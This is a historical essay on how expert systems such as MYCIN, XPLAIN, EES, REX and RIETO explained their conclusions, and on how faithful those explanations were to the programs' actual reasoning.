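Strategy determines when to think of a rule, structure provides the categories for finding it, and support gives a reason to believe it. NEOMYCIN used explicit strategy and structure to make its diagnoses. Because a program can reach a diagnosis without support, Clancey concluded that support had to be stored separately and would partly duplicate the rules. He also applied the framework to other programs of the time, including DENDRAL, which analysed chemical structures, and HEARSAY, which interpreted speech. None contained support knowledge.

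### Two meanings of "compiled"

People on the project often called MYCIN's rules "compiled knowledge". *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that a rule A → B may stand for a longer chain, A → A1 → A2 → B. If physicians don't routinely measure A1 or A2, only the link from A to B matters in practice, so the rule omits the steps between.

This description suggests that the rule writers had the whole chain of reasoning in mind and cut out the middle, and some may have. Physicians know the word "leukopenia", for example, so whoever wrote the leukopenia rule probably left the concept out on purpose, to go straight from the white blood cell count to the organisms.

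But knowledge can also be compiled in the sense that an expert goes straight from A to B and has never consciously used the steps between. Clancey thought this described most of MYCIN's rules. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey didn't believe they were reporting steps they consciously took. The shortcuts worked because the skipped steps seldom differ between patients. Tetracycline, for example, binds in growing bones in much the same way from one child to the next, so physicians don't need to check this each time.

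The evidence for this is informal. Clancey gives no count of the physicians or the rules. A slow, tentative answer might also come from someone who learned the steps in medical school and has half forgotten them. Still, the distinction affects what can be recovered. Restoring the middle steps would reveal some of the reasoning of the rule's author only if the author had used those steps and then left them out. Otherwise, adding them gives a reason to trust the rule but doesn't show how the author reached it.

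### Did the explanations hide the real reasoning?

Clancey's finding can seem to show that MYCIN's explanations hid its real reasoning. Set out in full, the argument would be:

1. MYCIN's rules jump from evidence to conclusion and leave out the steps between.
2. MYCIN's explanations repeated the rules without adding those steps.
3. The missing steps are the real reasons for MYCIN's conclusions.
4. An explanation that leaves out the real reasons for a conclusion hides the reasoning behind it.
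5. Therefore, MYCIN's explanations hid its real reasoning.

The tetracycline and leukopenia rules do skip steps, and WHY and HOW could only repeat what was in the rules. Leaving out the real reasons for a conclusion does hide the reasoning. But the missing steps are reasons why the rules are correct. MYCIN never used them to conclude anything, so they were not the real reasons for its conclusions.

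MYCIN's output depended on the age written in its tetracycline rule, not on the facts about teeth. If researchers discovered that tetracycline doesn't harm children's teeth, the rule would lose its justification, but MYCIN would still withhold the drug from four-year-olds until someone edited the rule. If someone changed the age in the rule from eight to three, the rule would no longer stop a four-year-old from getting the drug.

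An explanation that mentions only the child's age is therefore faithful, because it omits nothing that MYCIN used in applying the rule, though it doesn't justify the rule. Mentioning the teeth could even have made the explanation false. "MYCIN withheld tetracycline to protect the child's teeth" is more convincing than "MYCIN withheld tetracycline because the child is four", but it attributes to the program a concern that only people had. An accurate explanation with a justification would separate the program's reason from the physicians' reason: MYCIN withheld the drug because the child is under eight, and physicians follow this rule because the drug discolours growing teeth.

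Clancey notes that medical teachers have long told students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but low glucose is still a valid sign and the phrase still helps people remember it. A program with a rule about glucose would have made the same diagnoses whether or not its designers believed the old explanation.

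MYCIN had a tetracycline rule partly because the drug can damage teeth, and its explanations left that out. If a program's reasoning includes the reasons its rules were written, MYCIN's explanations did not fully reveal its reasoning. But the omission gives no reason to doubt its reports of which rules it had applied.

The gap could lead to false statements when a program did more than repeat the rules. GUIDON had to judge the student's reason, but the rule didn't identify which clause was the evidence, so GUIDON wrongly told the student that age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. MYCIN's own explanation system would have printed the whole rule and left the student to work out which clause was the evidence.

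### Reasons that MYCIN could print but not use

Some rules did come with written reasons. In 1976, Davis had proposed that the builders record each rule's author, date and justification to help them maintain the knowledge base. Clancey reproduces the record for RULE578, which Victor Yu wrote. The rule gives suggestive evidence (.5) for *Pseudomonas* if a patient with bacterial meningitis has serious burns and no organisms were visible on the stained sample.

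The justification describes how bacteria colonise a burn. The surface is sterile for a very short time, and then a mixture of organisms arrives, most of them Gram-positive. By the third day Gram-negative organisms dominate, and by the fifth they have spread well below the surface. The justification lists *Pseudomonas* among the organisms physicians most often find in burn patients and describes it as frequently fatal. It also cites a five-year study of burn patients.

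MYCIN couldn't use this note, though a physician could learn a lot from it. The builders write in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the program treated justifications and citations only as "text strings to be printed". The note describes changes over five days, but RULE578 has no clause about when the burn happened, so MYCIN would give *Pseudomonas* the same .5 whether the burn was a few hours or a week old. A physician who had read the note might discount the evidence if the burn was fresh.

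A printed note could give a physician much of what WHY explanations lacked. But like other canned text, it could become outdated, and it didn't help the program handle cases the rule didn't fit.

### Knowing when to break a rule

Experts sometimes break their own rules, and Clancey argued that they can do so because they know the reasons for them. Suppose a four-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the drug most likely to cure it. The physician may prescribe it because the infection might kill the child and the drug won't. The tetracycline will still bind in the child's bones and discolour the teeth. Only the last step of the reasoning changes, because discoloured teeth are normally a good enough reason to avoid a drug but not when the alternative may be death. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children didn't mention discoloured teeth, so the program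 couldn't weigh them against the child's life.

A rule author who foresaw this case could have written an exception, but Clancey's other example would have been much harder to foresee. *Coccidioides* is a fungus that can cause meningitis, and people normally caught it in California's San Joaquin Valley. A student might ask GUIDON whether the patient had ever lived there. But in the 1970s or shortly before, people in the San Francisco Bay Area caught it without going to the Valley. Newspapers reported that "freak southeastern winds" had carried the fungus there.

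The Bay Area cases didn't fit the usual link between the disease and the Valley, but the patients had still caught it in the usual way, through contact with the fungus. A physician who knows that a stay in the Valley matters only because it exposes people to the fungus can make sense of a patient who was exposed at home. A program that has only the link between the Valley and the disease can't explain such a case.

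Clancey offers these cases as an illustration and doesn't describe giving them to MYCIN. Many physicians might not have thought of the wind either until somebody told them, but they could then apply that knowledge to the next patient immediately, while MYCIN would have needed a new rule.

The missing reasons also made the rules harder to maintain. MYCIN used the concept of a "significant" organism to decide what to treat. Over time, "significant" came to cover both evidence of an infection and a culture free from contamination. Rule authors could be this vague without harming MYCIN's performance, as long as their rules linked the evidence to something that led to the right result. But the next person to edit the rules had to guess what "significant" meant.

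### Where can a justification stop?

If MYCIN should have given reasons for its rules, it is hard to say how many would have been enough. The four steps for tetracycline don't explain how the drug binds to bone, which molecules take part or what conditions they need. Answering a few more such questions would lead to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey saw that these questions had no natural end and that the choice of steps was arbitrary. One could therefore argue that every explanation has to stop somewhere and that MYCIN's merely stopped early.

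Clancey replied that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the reader already understands. Most rules against prescribing a drug exist because the drug causes an undesirable change in the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. Readers who know this pattern will be satisfied to learn that tetracycline discolours teeth, and won't ask why people don't want black teeth. MYCIN's explanation stopped at the child's age, which doesn't connect to any such pattern.

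This is a good reply, but it makes the right stopping point depend on the reader and how deeply they want to understand the rule. By 1993, Clancey had gone further and no longer regarded justifications as objective accounts of why a rule is correct. One can check a report of inference steps against the rule trace, but the tetracycline rule has no definite list of reasons to check a justification against.

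Clancey wrote a small program to show that his idea could work for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. He assumed that readers would know the general story of a bacterial infection. An organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For each piece of evidence in the rules, the program had a description of the part it played in this story. It explained a rule in three steps:

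1. Remove the context clauses, such as the one requiring bacterial meningitis, and the screening clauses, such as the one about the age of an alcoholic patient.
2. Find the evidence that is left. In the vast majority of rules, this was a single clause.
3. Print the part of the story that this evidence supports.

In RULE535, the only condition left is alcoholism. The program explains that an alcoholic patient may inhale secretions, which can carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that such a patient is a compromised host. The reader has to fill in the rest, including that pneumococcus normally lives in the mouth and throat and that it travels through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

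When a rule had more than one clause left, Clancey could always pick out one as the main evidence and explain how the others limited it. In one rule, a rash of a certain type suggests *Neisseria*, provided that the patient doesn't have leukaemia. The rash is the evidence, but leukaemia could also have caused it, in which case the rash would tell the physician little about the infection. Leukaemia itself isn't evidence against *Neisseria*.

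These explanations would probably help a student more than the printed rules, but they are less complete as reports of what MYCIN did. MYCIN never considered how organisms reach the lungs, although that story gives a better reason to believe the rule than the printed version does. MYCIN did check the patient's age, and the rule would have failed for a 15-year-old, but the program removes this clause before explaining the rule.

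If MYCIN had used the story to make its diagnoses, a single explanation could have served both purposes. Clancey considered rewriting the rules to follow the story but thought this was often a poor way to diagnose an infection. Nobody can directly confirm every step of the story, and physicians often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have made the diagnosis. For example, once they know a patient has pneumonia, they conclude that the bacteria in the blood came from the lungs. A program that had to establish the route first would often lack the evidence to do so.

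Physicians think about causes when a finding is unusual. *Streptococcus viridans* normally lives in the mouth, so if it turns up in the heart, they want to know how it got there and may ask about recent dental work. They also use their knowledge of causes to check that a finished diagnosis makes sense. Clancey therefore wanted programs to have this knowledge, but he didn't think they should base every diagnosis on it.

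The builders were somewhat more hopeful about putting the steps into rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* suggests that an expert could "decompile" a rule into its causal steps, and that the main difficulty would be building and maintaining the larger set of rules. But these rules would be less flexible than a circuit diagram, which an engineer can use in many different ways, because the program could use each step only within its own chain.

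Somebody had to supply the reasons for the rules, and doing so after the rules were finished was slow. When Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to find out what the clauses and rules were for. XPLAIN, a system from MIT, avoided this problem by recording the reasons as it generated the program.

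## Recording reasons while the program is written: XPLAIN and its successor

William Swartout, who built XPLAIN at MIT, had run into much the same problem as Clancey. Programmers need to know why a step is right when they write it, but the program can carry out the step without that knowledge. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares this to people baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The program he was trying to explain consisted of step-by-step procedures instead of if-then rules, so the missing reasons were not unique to MYCIN's rules.

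### What medical staff wanted to know

The program was the Digitalis Advisor, which helped physicians choose doses of digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. Gorry, whose essay had influenced MYCIN's builders, had developed the program at MIT with two colleagues. A toxic dose of digitalis is not much larger than a useful one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it, so the Advisor lowered the dose when it found a condition that increased the patient's sensitivity.

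Swartout (1977), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, had already enabled the program to describe its methods in English, along with how it had applied them in a particular session. In the spring of 1979, he ran informal trials to find out what else people would ask. Medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud, and Swartout answered them himself and taped the sessions. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, sorts the questions into three kinds:

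| Kind of question | Example from the trials | Could the old Advisor answer this kind? | Could XPLAIN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | How does the program calculate its goal for the body's store of digitalis? | Yes | Yes |
| Justification | Why make a temporary reduction in the dose? | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a term | Is kidney function "stable" if it is abnormal but not changing? | No | No |

Swartout did no formal analysis and doesn't report how many people took part, so the trials show that users asked for justifications but not how often. He explained the temporary dose reduction by saying that the patient was due for surgery, and that even surgery on another part of the body can make someone more sensitive to digitalis. He had to supply that fact himself, because the program could lower the dose without it.

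### Bookkeeping without medicine

The old Advisor explained its methods by translating its code into English, much as MYCIN translated its rules. In shortened form, this is how it described its check for high calcium:

1. If the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium into a vein, set the reduction factor for high calcium to 0.75 and add high calcium to the reasons for reduction.
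2. Otherwise, remove high calcium from the reasons for reduction and set the factor to 1.00.

This accurately describes the code, but it doesn't explain why high calcium should lower the dose. Typing WHY at the calcium question didn't give the reason either. The program replied that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, which was part of checking sensitivities, which was part of beginning therapy.

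The medical reason is that high calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. If several parts set the pace at once, the patient may develop a dangerous irregular heartbeat such as ventricular fibrillation.

The printouts also included many bookkeeping steps. When a patient had myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the Advisor reported four operations. Three only updated internal lists of conditions. The other set a reduction factor to 0.67, and the physician had to guess that this lowered the dose. Omitting the bookkeeping would have made the report less complete but much more useful.

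### From a general goal to a justified step

Swartout solved this by having a computer write the Advisor and record how it did so. He had first planned to write such records by hand because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. But he found that once the knowledge was in a form that could support good explanations, generating the program from it was not much more difficult.

XPLAIN had five parts:

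| Part | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Domain model | Held medical facts, such as that high calcium increases automaticity |
| Domain principles | Held general methods, such as how to allow for a drug's toxic effects |
| Writer | Generated the program by applying the principles to the facts |
| Refinement structure | Recorded the Writer's work as a tree, from general goals down to single operations |
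| English generator | Answered users' questions from this record |

The domain model resembled what medical students learn in class during their first two years, and the principles resembled what they learn in the next two by watching experienced physicians.

The Writer produced the calcium check as follows:

1. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
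2. It found a domain principle for anticipating toxicity. This principle included a pattern to look for, in which some finding causes a dangerous change and a higher level of the drug causes the same change. It also included a method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it.
3. It searched the domain model for findings that fitted the pattern. High calcium did, because calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium and damage to the heart muscle also fitted.
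4. It filled in the method for each finding. For calcium, the result was: if calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis, and otherwise maintain it.
5. It broke these instructions down further until it reached built-in operations such as comparing and multiplying numbers.

In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium level is 13. The finished program compares this with a threshold of 11, finds that calcium is high, and multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

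If the physician typed WHY when the program asked for the calcium level, the English generator put together an answer from the refinement structure:

| Content of the answer | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The program is anticipating digitalis toxicity | The goal above the calcium check |
| High calcium also increases automaticity | The principle's pattern, filled in with facts from the domain model |
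| So, as with low potassium, the program reduces the dose if calcium is high | The principle's method, filled in for calcium |

The word "also" and the comparison with potassium appear because the physician had just asked WHY about potassium. The answer to that question had described the whole chain from automaticity to ventricular fibrillation, so the program didn't repeat it.

XPLAIN could also leave housekeeping steps out of its explanations. Its developers marked certain steps in a principle as of interest only to programmers, and every step the Writer generated from them carried the same mark. The English generator skipped these steps for physicians but could include them for someone maintaining the program.

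XPLAIN could also explain a principle without going through each step. The old Advisor's overview of sensitivities simply listed its checks, first calcium, then potassium, and so on. XPLAIN could state what the items had in common, which was that each could cause a dangerous change that digitalis could also cause. Its sentences were no more sophisticated than the old Advisor's. Swartout attributes the improvement mainly to the refinement structure, which gave the generator better material to translate.

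### When two reasons apply at once

The instructions for calcium and potassium don't specify what to do for a patient with both abnormalities. The program might reduce the dose once or twice. The Writer treated this as another goal, and chose to make both reductions only if three conditions held:

- Neither abnormality causes the other. Otherwise, the program would reduce the dose twice for a single underlying problem.
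- Having both is worse than having just one.
- Each reduction multiplies the dose by a number below 1. Repeated subtraction could eventually produce a negative dose.

MYCIN made no such checks before combining certainty factors, which was the problem behind Clancey's umbrella example. XPLAIN's conditions show that a program can check whether a way of combining recommendations is appropriate before using it, but they would not have fixed MYCIN's formula, because they concern causes rather than probabilities.

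In *Towards Explicit Integration of Knowledge in Expert Systems*, Mostow and Swartout (1986) studied how MYCIN's drug selection algorithm handled competing recommendations. They found that builders of expert systems usually either wrote the rules so that recommendations didn't compete or relied on a single method built into the inference engine, such as the certainty factor formula. MYCIN's algorithm used several techniques to reconcile its different aims. Mostow and Swartout argued that expert systems need more than one such technique, and that builders should make each technique and its assumptions explicit so that a program can explain them.

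MYCIN left some of its design rationale implicit. For example, the order of the algorithm's numbered instructions determined how to balance the number of drugs against their quality, but CHRONICLER had no record of the reasons for that balance.

Similarly, XPLAIN checked that the effects of high calcium and low potassium added up, but it couldn't explain this check to a physician. Swartout had regarded such checks as a programmer's concern. He later conceded that whether two effects add up is partly a medical question, and that the program should be able to answer it.

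### What the justifications were faithful to

XPLAIN's answer about calcium mentions automaticity, but the finished program did not reason about automaticity when it advised on a patient. It compared 13 with 11 and multiplied by 0.8. The reasoning about causes happened earlier, when the Writer generated the program. The answer therefore accurately described how the program came to include a calcium check, not an inference about this patient's heart.

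This connection is still closer than the one in MYCIN between the tetracycline rule and the facts about children's teeth, which had no effect on MYCIN's advice. If someone removed the link between calcium and automaticity from XPLAIN's domain model and ran the Writer again, high calcium would no longer fit the pattern and the new program would not check for it. But the existing program would keep lowering the dose for high calcium until someone replaced it.

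The justifications also went no deeper than what people had entered. The domain model stated that calcium increases automaticity, but not how. Its causal links had no numbers, so a physician could find out why the new program reduced the dose but not why it multiplied the dose by 0.8 when the old Advisor had used 0.75, or why the threshold had moved from 10 to 11.

One could object that the refinement structure was a rationalisation. Swartout wanted the Writer to reproduce the intent of the old Advisor, so he already knew roughly what program the facts and principles had to produce. The Advisor's original programmers may have decided to check calcium for different reasons, perhaps because a textbook recommended it.

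The best reply is that the method didn't always reproduce the old program. The old Advisor treated myxedema, like high calcium, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. While preparing the domain model, Swartout realised that its effect did not add to the others in the way the principles required. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema instead slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should therefore have accounted for myxedema when calculating how quickly the patient excreted the drug.

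The old Advisor had accurately reported that it set the factor for myxedema to 0.67, but it had given no medical reason that anyone could dispute. Having to state a reason exposed the mistake. This is only one case, and the developer, rather than a physician reading an explanation, noticed the problem. But it shows that the derivation could reveal errors in the program as well as justify what was already there.

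Swartout also considered having XPLAIN give simplified explanations that were deliberately inaccurate, which he called "white lies". The old Advisor had cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version cut it more the lower the potassium was. The threshold is easier to understand, so Swartout suggested that the program could describe it first and then explain the difference. XPLAIN never gave such explanations, and they would have been unfaithful unless the program made clear that it was describing an older method.

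### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout continued the work after moving to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California. In 1985, *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, by Neches, Swartout and Moore, presented an approach that aimed to capture the unstated knowledge behind a program's design, to help both its users and the people who maintained it. This approach became the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework.

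EES kept XPLAIN's central idea of generating a program from facts and general methods while recording each step. It added a way to restate a goal when no method matched it. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, illustrates this with a program that suggested improvements to other people's LISP code. One of its suggestions was to replace SETQ, a command that gives a value to a simple variable, with SETF, which can also give values to other kinds of storage location. EES derived this suggestion as follows:

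1. The goal was to make the code easier to maintain, so EES looked for a way to apply all changes that improve maintainability. It had no method for this.
2. It split the goal into changes that involve a single expression and changes that involve several parts of the code. It still had no method for either group as a whole.
3. For the single-expression changes, it replaced "improve maintainability" with its definition: the new command has a more general use than the old one.
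4. It listed the particular changes that met this definition, including SETQ to SETF, and found a method for applying each one.

The record of these steps lets the program justify its suggestion. When the user types "Why?", the program replies that it is trying to make the code easier to maintain and that replacing SETQ with SETF does this. When the user types "Why?" again, the program gives the definition from step 3 and explains that SETF has the more general use. Paris acknowledges that some programmers would disagree with the claim that SETF makes code easier to maintain. The explanation is especially valuable to them because it shows exactly which claim to reject.

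MYCIN would have interpreted the second "Why?" as a request to move up to the next goal, and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability. EES interpreted it as a question about the statement it had just made, as most people would. It could do this because it recorded the plan behind each explanation, including what the explanation was meant to convey and how. When the user later replied "Huh?" to a definition, EES found from this record that it had just given a definition, so it tried examples instead.

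Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, drew on this work to list nine requirements. They put fidelity first, requiring an explanation to accurately reflect the program's knowledge and reasoning. Five others concern communication. A program should draw on several kinds of knowledge, organise its explanations naturally, answer follow-up questions, have more than one way to explain something, and adapt to the user and the conversation. The last three require the explanation system to be easy to extend, usable in different fields, and able to learn from experience.

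Moore and Paris argue that to ensure its explanations are faithful, a program must generate them from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They rule out canned text and templates because these may become inaccurate when the program changes. This is a good argument against canned text, but ruling out templates is too strict, because MYCIN filled its templates from its current rules.

Paris writes that EES's explanations were "always guaranteed to be accurate" because they came from the underlying knowledge. This guarantee depends on the software that selected and translated the knowledge. It also doesn't mean the explanations were complete, since EES deliberately left out steps. To justify a suggestion, EES looked through all the goals the suggestion served and normally cited only the most specific one that the user shared. This avoided telling users what they already knew, but the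 program could be wrong about what they knew.

### The cost of recording reasons

This method required far more work than printing a trace. Before the Writer could generate anything, developers had to supply the facts, the general methods and a consistent set of terms for both. Paris calls capturing the complete reasoning behind a system's design "a daunting task", and EES recorded only the parts important for explanations. XPLAIN generated only part of the Digitalis Advisor. It covered anticipating and assessing toxicity, but not assessing whether the drug was helping, adjusting the dose in response, or calculating how quickly the body removed it.

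Swartout doubted that inferring the reasons from a finished program's code would take much less effort than recording them while the program was written. The analysis would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN did, and the same piece of code might be consistent with several different reasons.

The extra work made programs easier to change. Developers could correct a fact or a method in one place and regenerate the program, instead of searching for every rule that depended on it. Most of Swartout's principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would also have worked for other drugs, given a different domain model. But neither Swartout nor Paris reports a test of whether users understood these explanations better than a trace, or made better decisions with them.

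EES remained a research system. Its developers used it to build demonstration programs, including one for diagnosing faults in computer networks and another for assisting cardiologists in intensive care. By 1990, almost all commercial tools for building expert systems had adopted MYCIN's style of explanation, which needed only a record of the rules. A doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania built an expert system with EES, and a project on retrieving information from databases used its idea of restating goals. But other groups most often reused the text planner, which decided how to present an explanation. Researchers in Germany adapted it to generate text and combine that text with pictures, and Moore used it in tutoring programs at the University of Pittsburgh. These projects did not adopt EES's method of deriving a program from recorded reasons.

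## Explanations written for the user instead of copied from the program

Deciding how to present an explanation is a separate problem from recording what a program did. A designer who starts from the user's needs has three options. The explanation can follow the program's steps, select among them, or tell a different story that supports the same conclusion. For the three-rule example, in which the program concludes that an organism from a blood sample needs treatment, the options might look like this:

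| Option | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Follow the steps | The sample is blood, so it came from a normally sterile site. The organism is also not a contaminant, so it is causing significant disease and needs treatment. |
| Select among the steps | The organism needs treatment because it came from the blood and is not a contaminant. |
| Tell a different story | The organism needs treatment because bacteria in the blood can spread to other organs. |

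The different story is true, but none of the program's rules mentions other organs.

MYCIN's explanations mostly followed the program's reasoning steps, though CHRONICLER rearranged the steps and TEIRESIAS let users skip some by adding a number to the WHY command. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) report in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* that users seldom added the number, because they had to choose the level of detail themselves.

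### Leaving out steps to suit the user

Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe built a prototype that chose the level of detail automatically. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The builders had already scored each concept for complexity and, separately, for importance, because some complex details matter a great deal and others hardly at all. To explain a chain of causes, the program took four steps:

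1. It kept the concepts at both ends of the chain.
2. It kept any concept whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and two points above it. Simpler concepts would probably be obvious to the user, and more complex ones too difficult.
3. It kept any other concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise.
4. It joined these concepts together, with a broader statement to bridge each gap.

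Their main example is a chain of eight concepts showing how overactive parathyroid glands, which help control the body's calcium, can cause kidney stones. Two of the concepts are osteoclasts, which are cells that break down bone, and cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside cells.

| Concept | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, after asking for more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | Shown | Shown | Shown |
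| Raised cyclic AMP | | | |
| More active osteoclasts | | | Shown |
| Bone breakdown | | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the blood | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the urine | | Shown | Shown |
| Calcium-based stones | | | |
| Kidney stones | Shown | Shown | Shown |

At expertise 3, the program looked for concepts with a complexity from 3 to 5. The only one between the glands and the stones was high blood calcium, with a complexity of 3, so the answer had two steps: the glands raise the calcium in the blood, and this causes the stones. Asking for more detail raised the upper limit to 7, which added bone breakdown and urinary calcium.

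At expertise 6, the complexity range was 6 to 8. Urinary calcium (complexity 7) and osteoclast activity (8) now appeared, but cyclic AMP (9) was still too complex. High blood calcium was now too simple, but it stayed because its importance was 8. The answer had five steps. For a user at expertise 7, high blood calcium would have dropped out, because its importance was only one point above the user's expertise.

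All these answers are faithful, since the program used the same network of causes for its reasoning and its explanations. They differ in how much they leave out, and this affects which mistakes a user can find. Wallis and Shortliffe mention that they simplified the chain by omitting that parathyroid hormone also makes the kidneys retain calcium, which would *lower* the calcium in the urine. A user at expertise 6 who knows this can object to the step about urine. At expertise 3, the first answer doesn't mention urine, so the user would have to ask for more detail before they could object.

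The short answers also hide uncertainty. They state every link as a plain cause, although several of the rules had certainty factors below 1.

Wallis and Shortliffe describe no trial with users. Their prototype also represented the user's expertise as a single number for every topic. They suggest that a better program would track what the user knew about each topic and correct itself when the user asked about something it had assumed they knew.

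### Explaining an inference in reverse

Some of the prototype's explanations differed from the program's reasoning in more than the steps they left out. One of its rules concerned bilirubin, a substance the body makes when it breaks down red blood cells. If there is too much bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus, the rule concludes that something may be destroying the fetus's red blood cells. The program reasoned from effect to cause, but when a user questioned the rule, it explained the connection from cause to effect. When the cells are destroyed, bilirubin enters the fetus's blood and then passes into the fluid.

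According to the program's explanation, the inference was also less certain than this mechanism, because the bilirubin could have come from the mother's blood. Her blood might have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier amniocentesis, in which a physician samples the fluid with a needle.

This is a good reason for the rule's certainty factor to be below 1, but the program did not calculate the number from it. Doing so would have required Bayes' rule:

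P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / the sum of the same product over all possible causes

Suppose cell destruction occurs in 2% of pregnancies and raises the bilirubin in 90% of those cases, while the mother's blood enters the fluid in 1% of pregnancies and raises it in 50%. If these are the only causes, the probability of cell destruction when bilirubin is high is .018/(.018 + .005), or about 78%. If the mother's blood entered the fluid three times as often, the probability would fall to about 55%. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that such frequencies are usually unavailable and differ from place to place, so they thought it more realistic to get the number directly from an expert. If the expert had given a number that was far too high, the program would have printed the same explanation.

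Even so, the answer would be more useful to a physician than the rule and its certainty factor alone, because it would remind a physician who knows that the patient had an amniocentesis last week to discount the evidence.

### Building a separate line of explanation

Michael Wick and William Thompson went further with REX, a program they described in 1992. They treated explanation as a new problem to solve after the expert system had finished, and gave REX its own knowledge for solving it. They called this approach reconstructive explanation. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how REX worked:

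1. The expert system produced a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter determined which clues to pass on.
3. An explanation module searched REX's own knowledge for concepts that would justify those clues.
4. Another module put the result into English.

The result was a chain of causes that led from the data to the expert system's conclusion. The chain had to agree with the clues that passed the filter, but could otherwise differ from the system's own reasoning. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the "line of reasoning" that the expert system followed from the "line of explanation" that the user receives. If the system's method is too complicated for its users, the explanation can substitute one that they understand. Designers can then choose the method that works best, even if it is hard to explain.

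RIETO, a later program based on the same idea, shows how far a program's explanation can differ from its reasoning. Kühn and Birk built it to explain plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe, and they describe it in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993). In their sample session, the user asks why the plan uses an insert (part of the cutting tool) of size 15 for the second cut. RIETO replies that a square insert of this size is recommended for cuts with a medium chip section. When the user asks for the source of this advice, RIETO names a basic textbook.

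RIETO found the recommendation without looking at how the planning program had chosen the insert. It searched the knowledge base for rules that met four conditions:

1. The rule has a conclusion about the size of the insert.
2. The rule applies to this job.
3. The rule agrees with the plan.
4. The rule is more specific to this case than the others that qualify.

The planner may also have used the textbook's recommendation. But if a programming error had made it choose size 15 for every job, RIETO would still have cited the chip section, as it would have if a machinist had written the plan by hand. With the error, the textbook's advice would still be a good reason to use the insert, but it would not be why the planner chose it.

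### Experts reconstruct their reasoning too

Wick defends this approach by comparing it with how human experts explain themselves. Experts often can't remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks, into a coherent account. Wick suggests that this freedom to go beyond what they remember may be part of why human explanations are so good.

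This may explain why people find reconstructed accounts easy to follow, but it doesn't make the accounts faithful. A physician who diagnosed pneumonia from a hunch could later explain the diagnosis convincingly by citing symptoms they hadn't used to reach it. Experts also reconstruct their reasoning partly because they have forgotten the details. A program can keep a complete record, so if its explanations ignore that record, it is because its designers built it that way.

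Wick also thinks that reconstruction could improve the reasoning itself. People who explain a problem to a colleague sometimes notice something they had missed. Similarly, a program that tries to justify a rule it learned from past cases might find an exception. This is an advantage over replaying a trace, which can only repeat the rule. But it works only if the explanation module can fail to find a justification and report the failure.

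### Can a good explanation hide a bad inference?

Kühn and Birk themselves acknowledge that a user who receives reasons the program did not use may be deceived. The user also has no guarantee that the program will apply the same knowledge to the next job. In the example of the faulty planner, a machinist who read RIETO's answer would expect the planner to choose a different insert for a heavier cut, but it wouldn't.

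They reply that different people need different explanations. Developers need the real trace to check that the program works correctly. Users mainly want to know whether the plan is good, so the best explanation for them draws on everything known about the subject, whether or not the planner used it. Such an explanation can even criticise the planner. If every relevant rule recommends a different size of insert, RIETO reports that it can't justify the planner's choice and lists those rules. A trace would have repeated whatever bad rule led to the choice.

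This reply is strong where the plan itself is wrong, but RIETO's design weakens it in two ways. First, RIETO's third condition selects rules that agree with the plan, which Kühn and Birk acknowledge is a bias in the plan's favour. Suppose the plan uses size 15, which one rule recommends, while three other rules recommend size 12. A user who asks "Why?" will see only the rule that recommends 15. To find the others, the user has to ask why the plan does not use size 12, or ask for all of RIETO's information about choosing the size. Second, the planner and RIETO share a knowledge base, so a false rule could both produce a bad plan and justify it.

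The reply is even weaker when the planner gets the right answer for the wrong reason. RIETO would then correctly approve the plan, but the planner's fault would stay hidden until a different job exposed it. Dividing explanations between developers and users doesn't solve this, because users are often the ones who see the program handle a new kind of case.

Fennel and Johannes proposed a compromise in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*. They accepted that an explanation need not reflect all the reasoning, but thought it should give at least a "feeling" for the program's search strategy. This is reasonable but hard to check, since they don't specify how much an explanation may differ from the search before it becomes misleading.

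In 1998, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that REX had to repeat much of the expert system's work to build its chain of causes. In their own program, which advised software engineers on computer security, the expert system filled in a second, simpler description of the problem while it reasoned. The program then generated explanations from that description. Their wording and structure could suit the user, but their facts came from the actual run.

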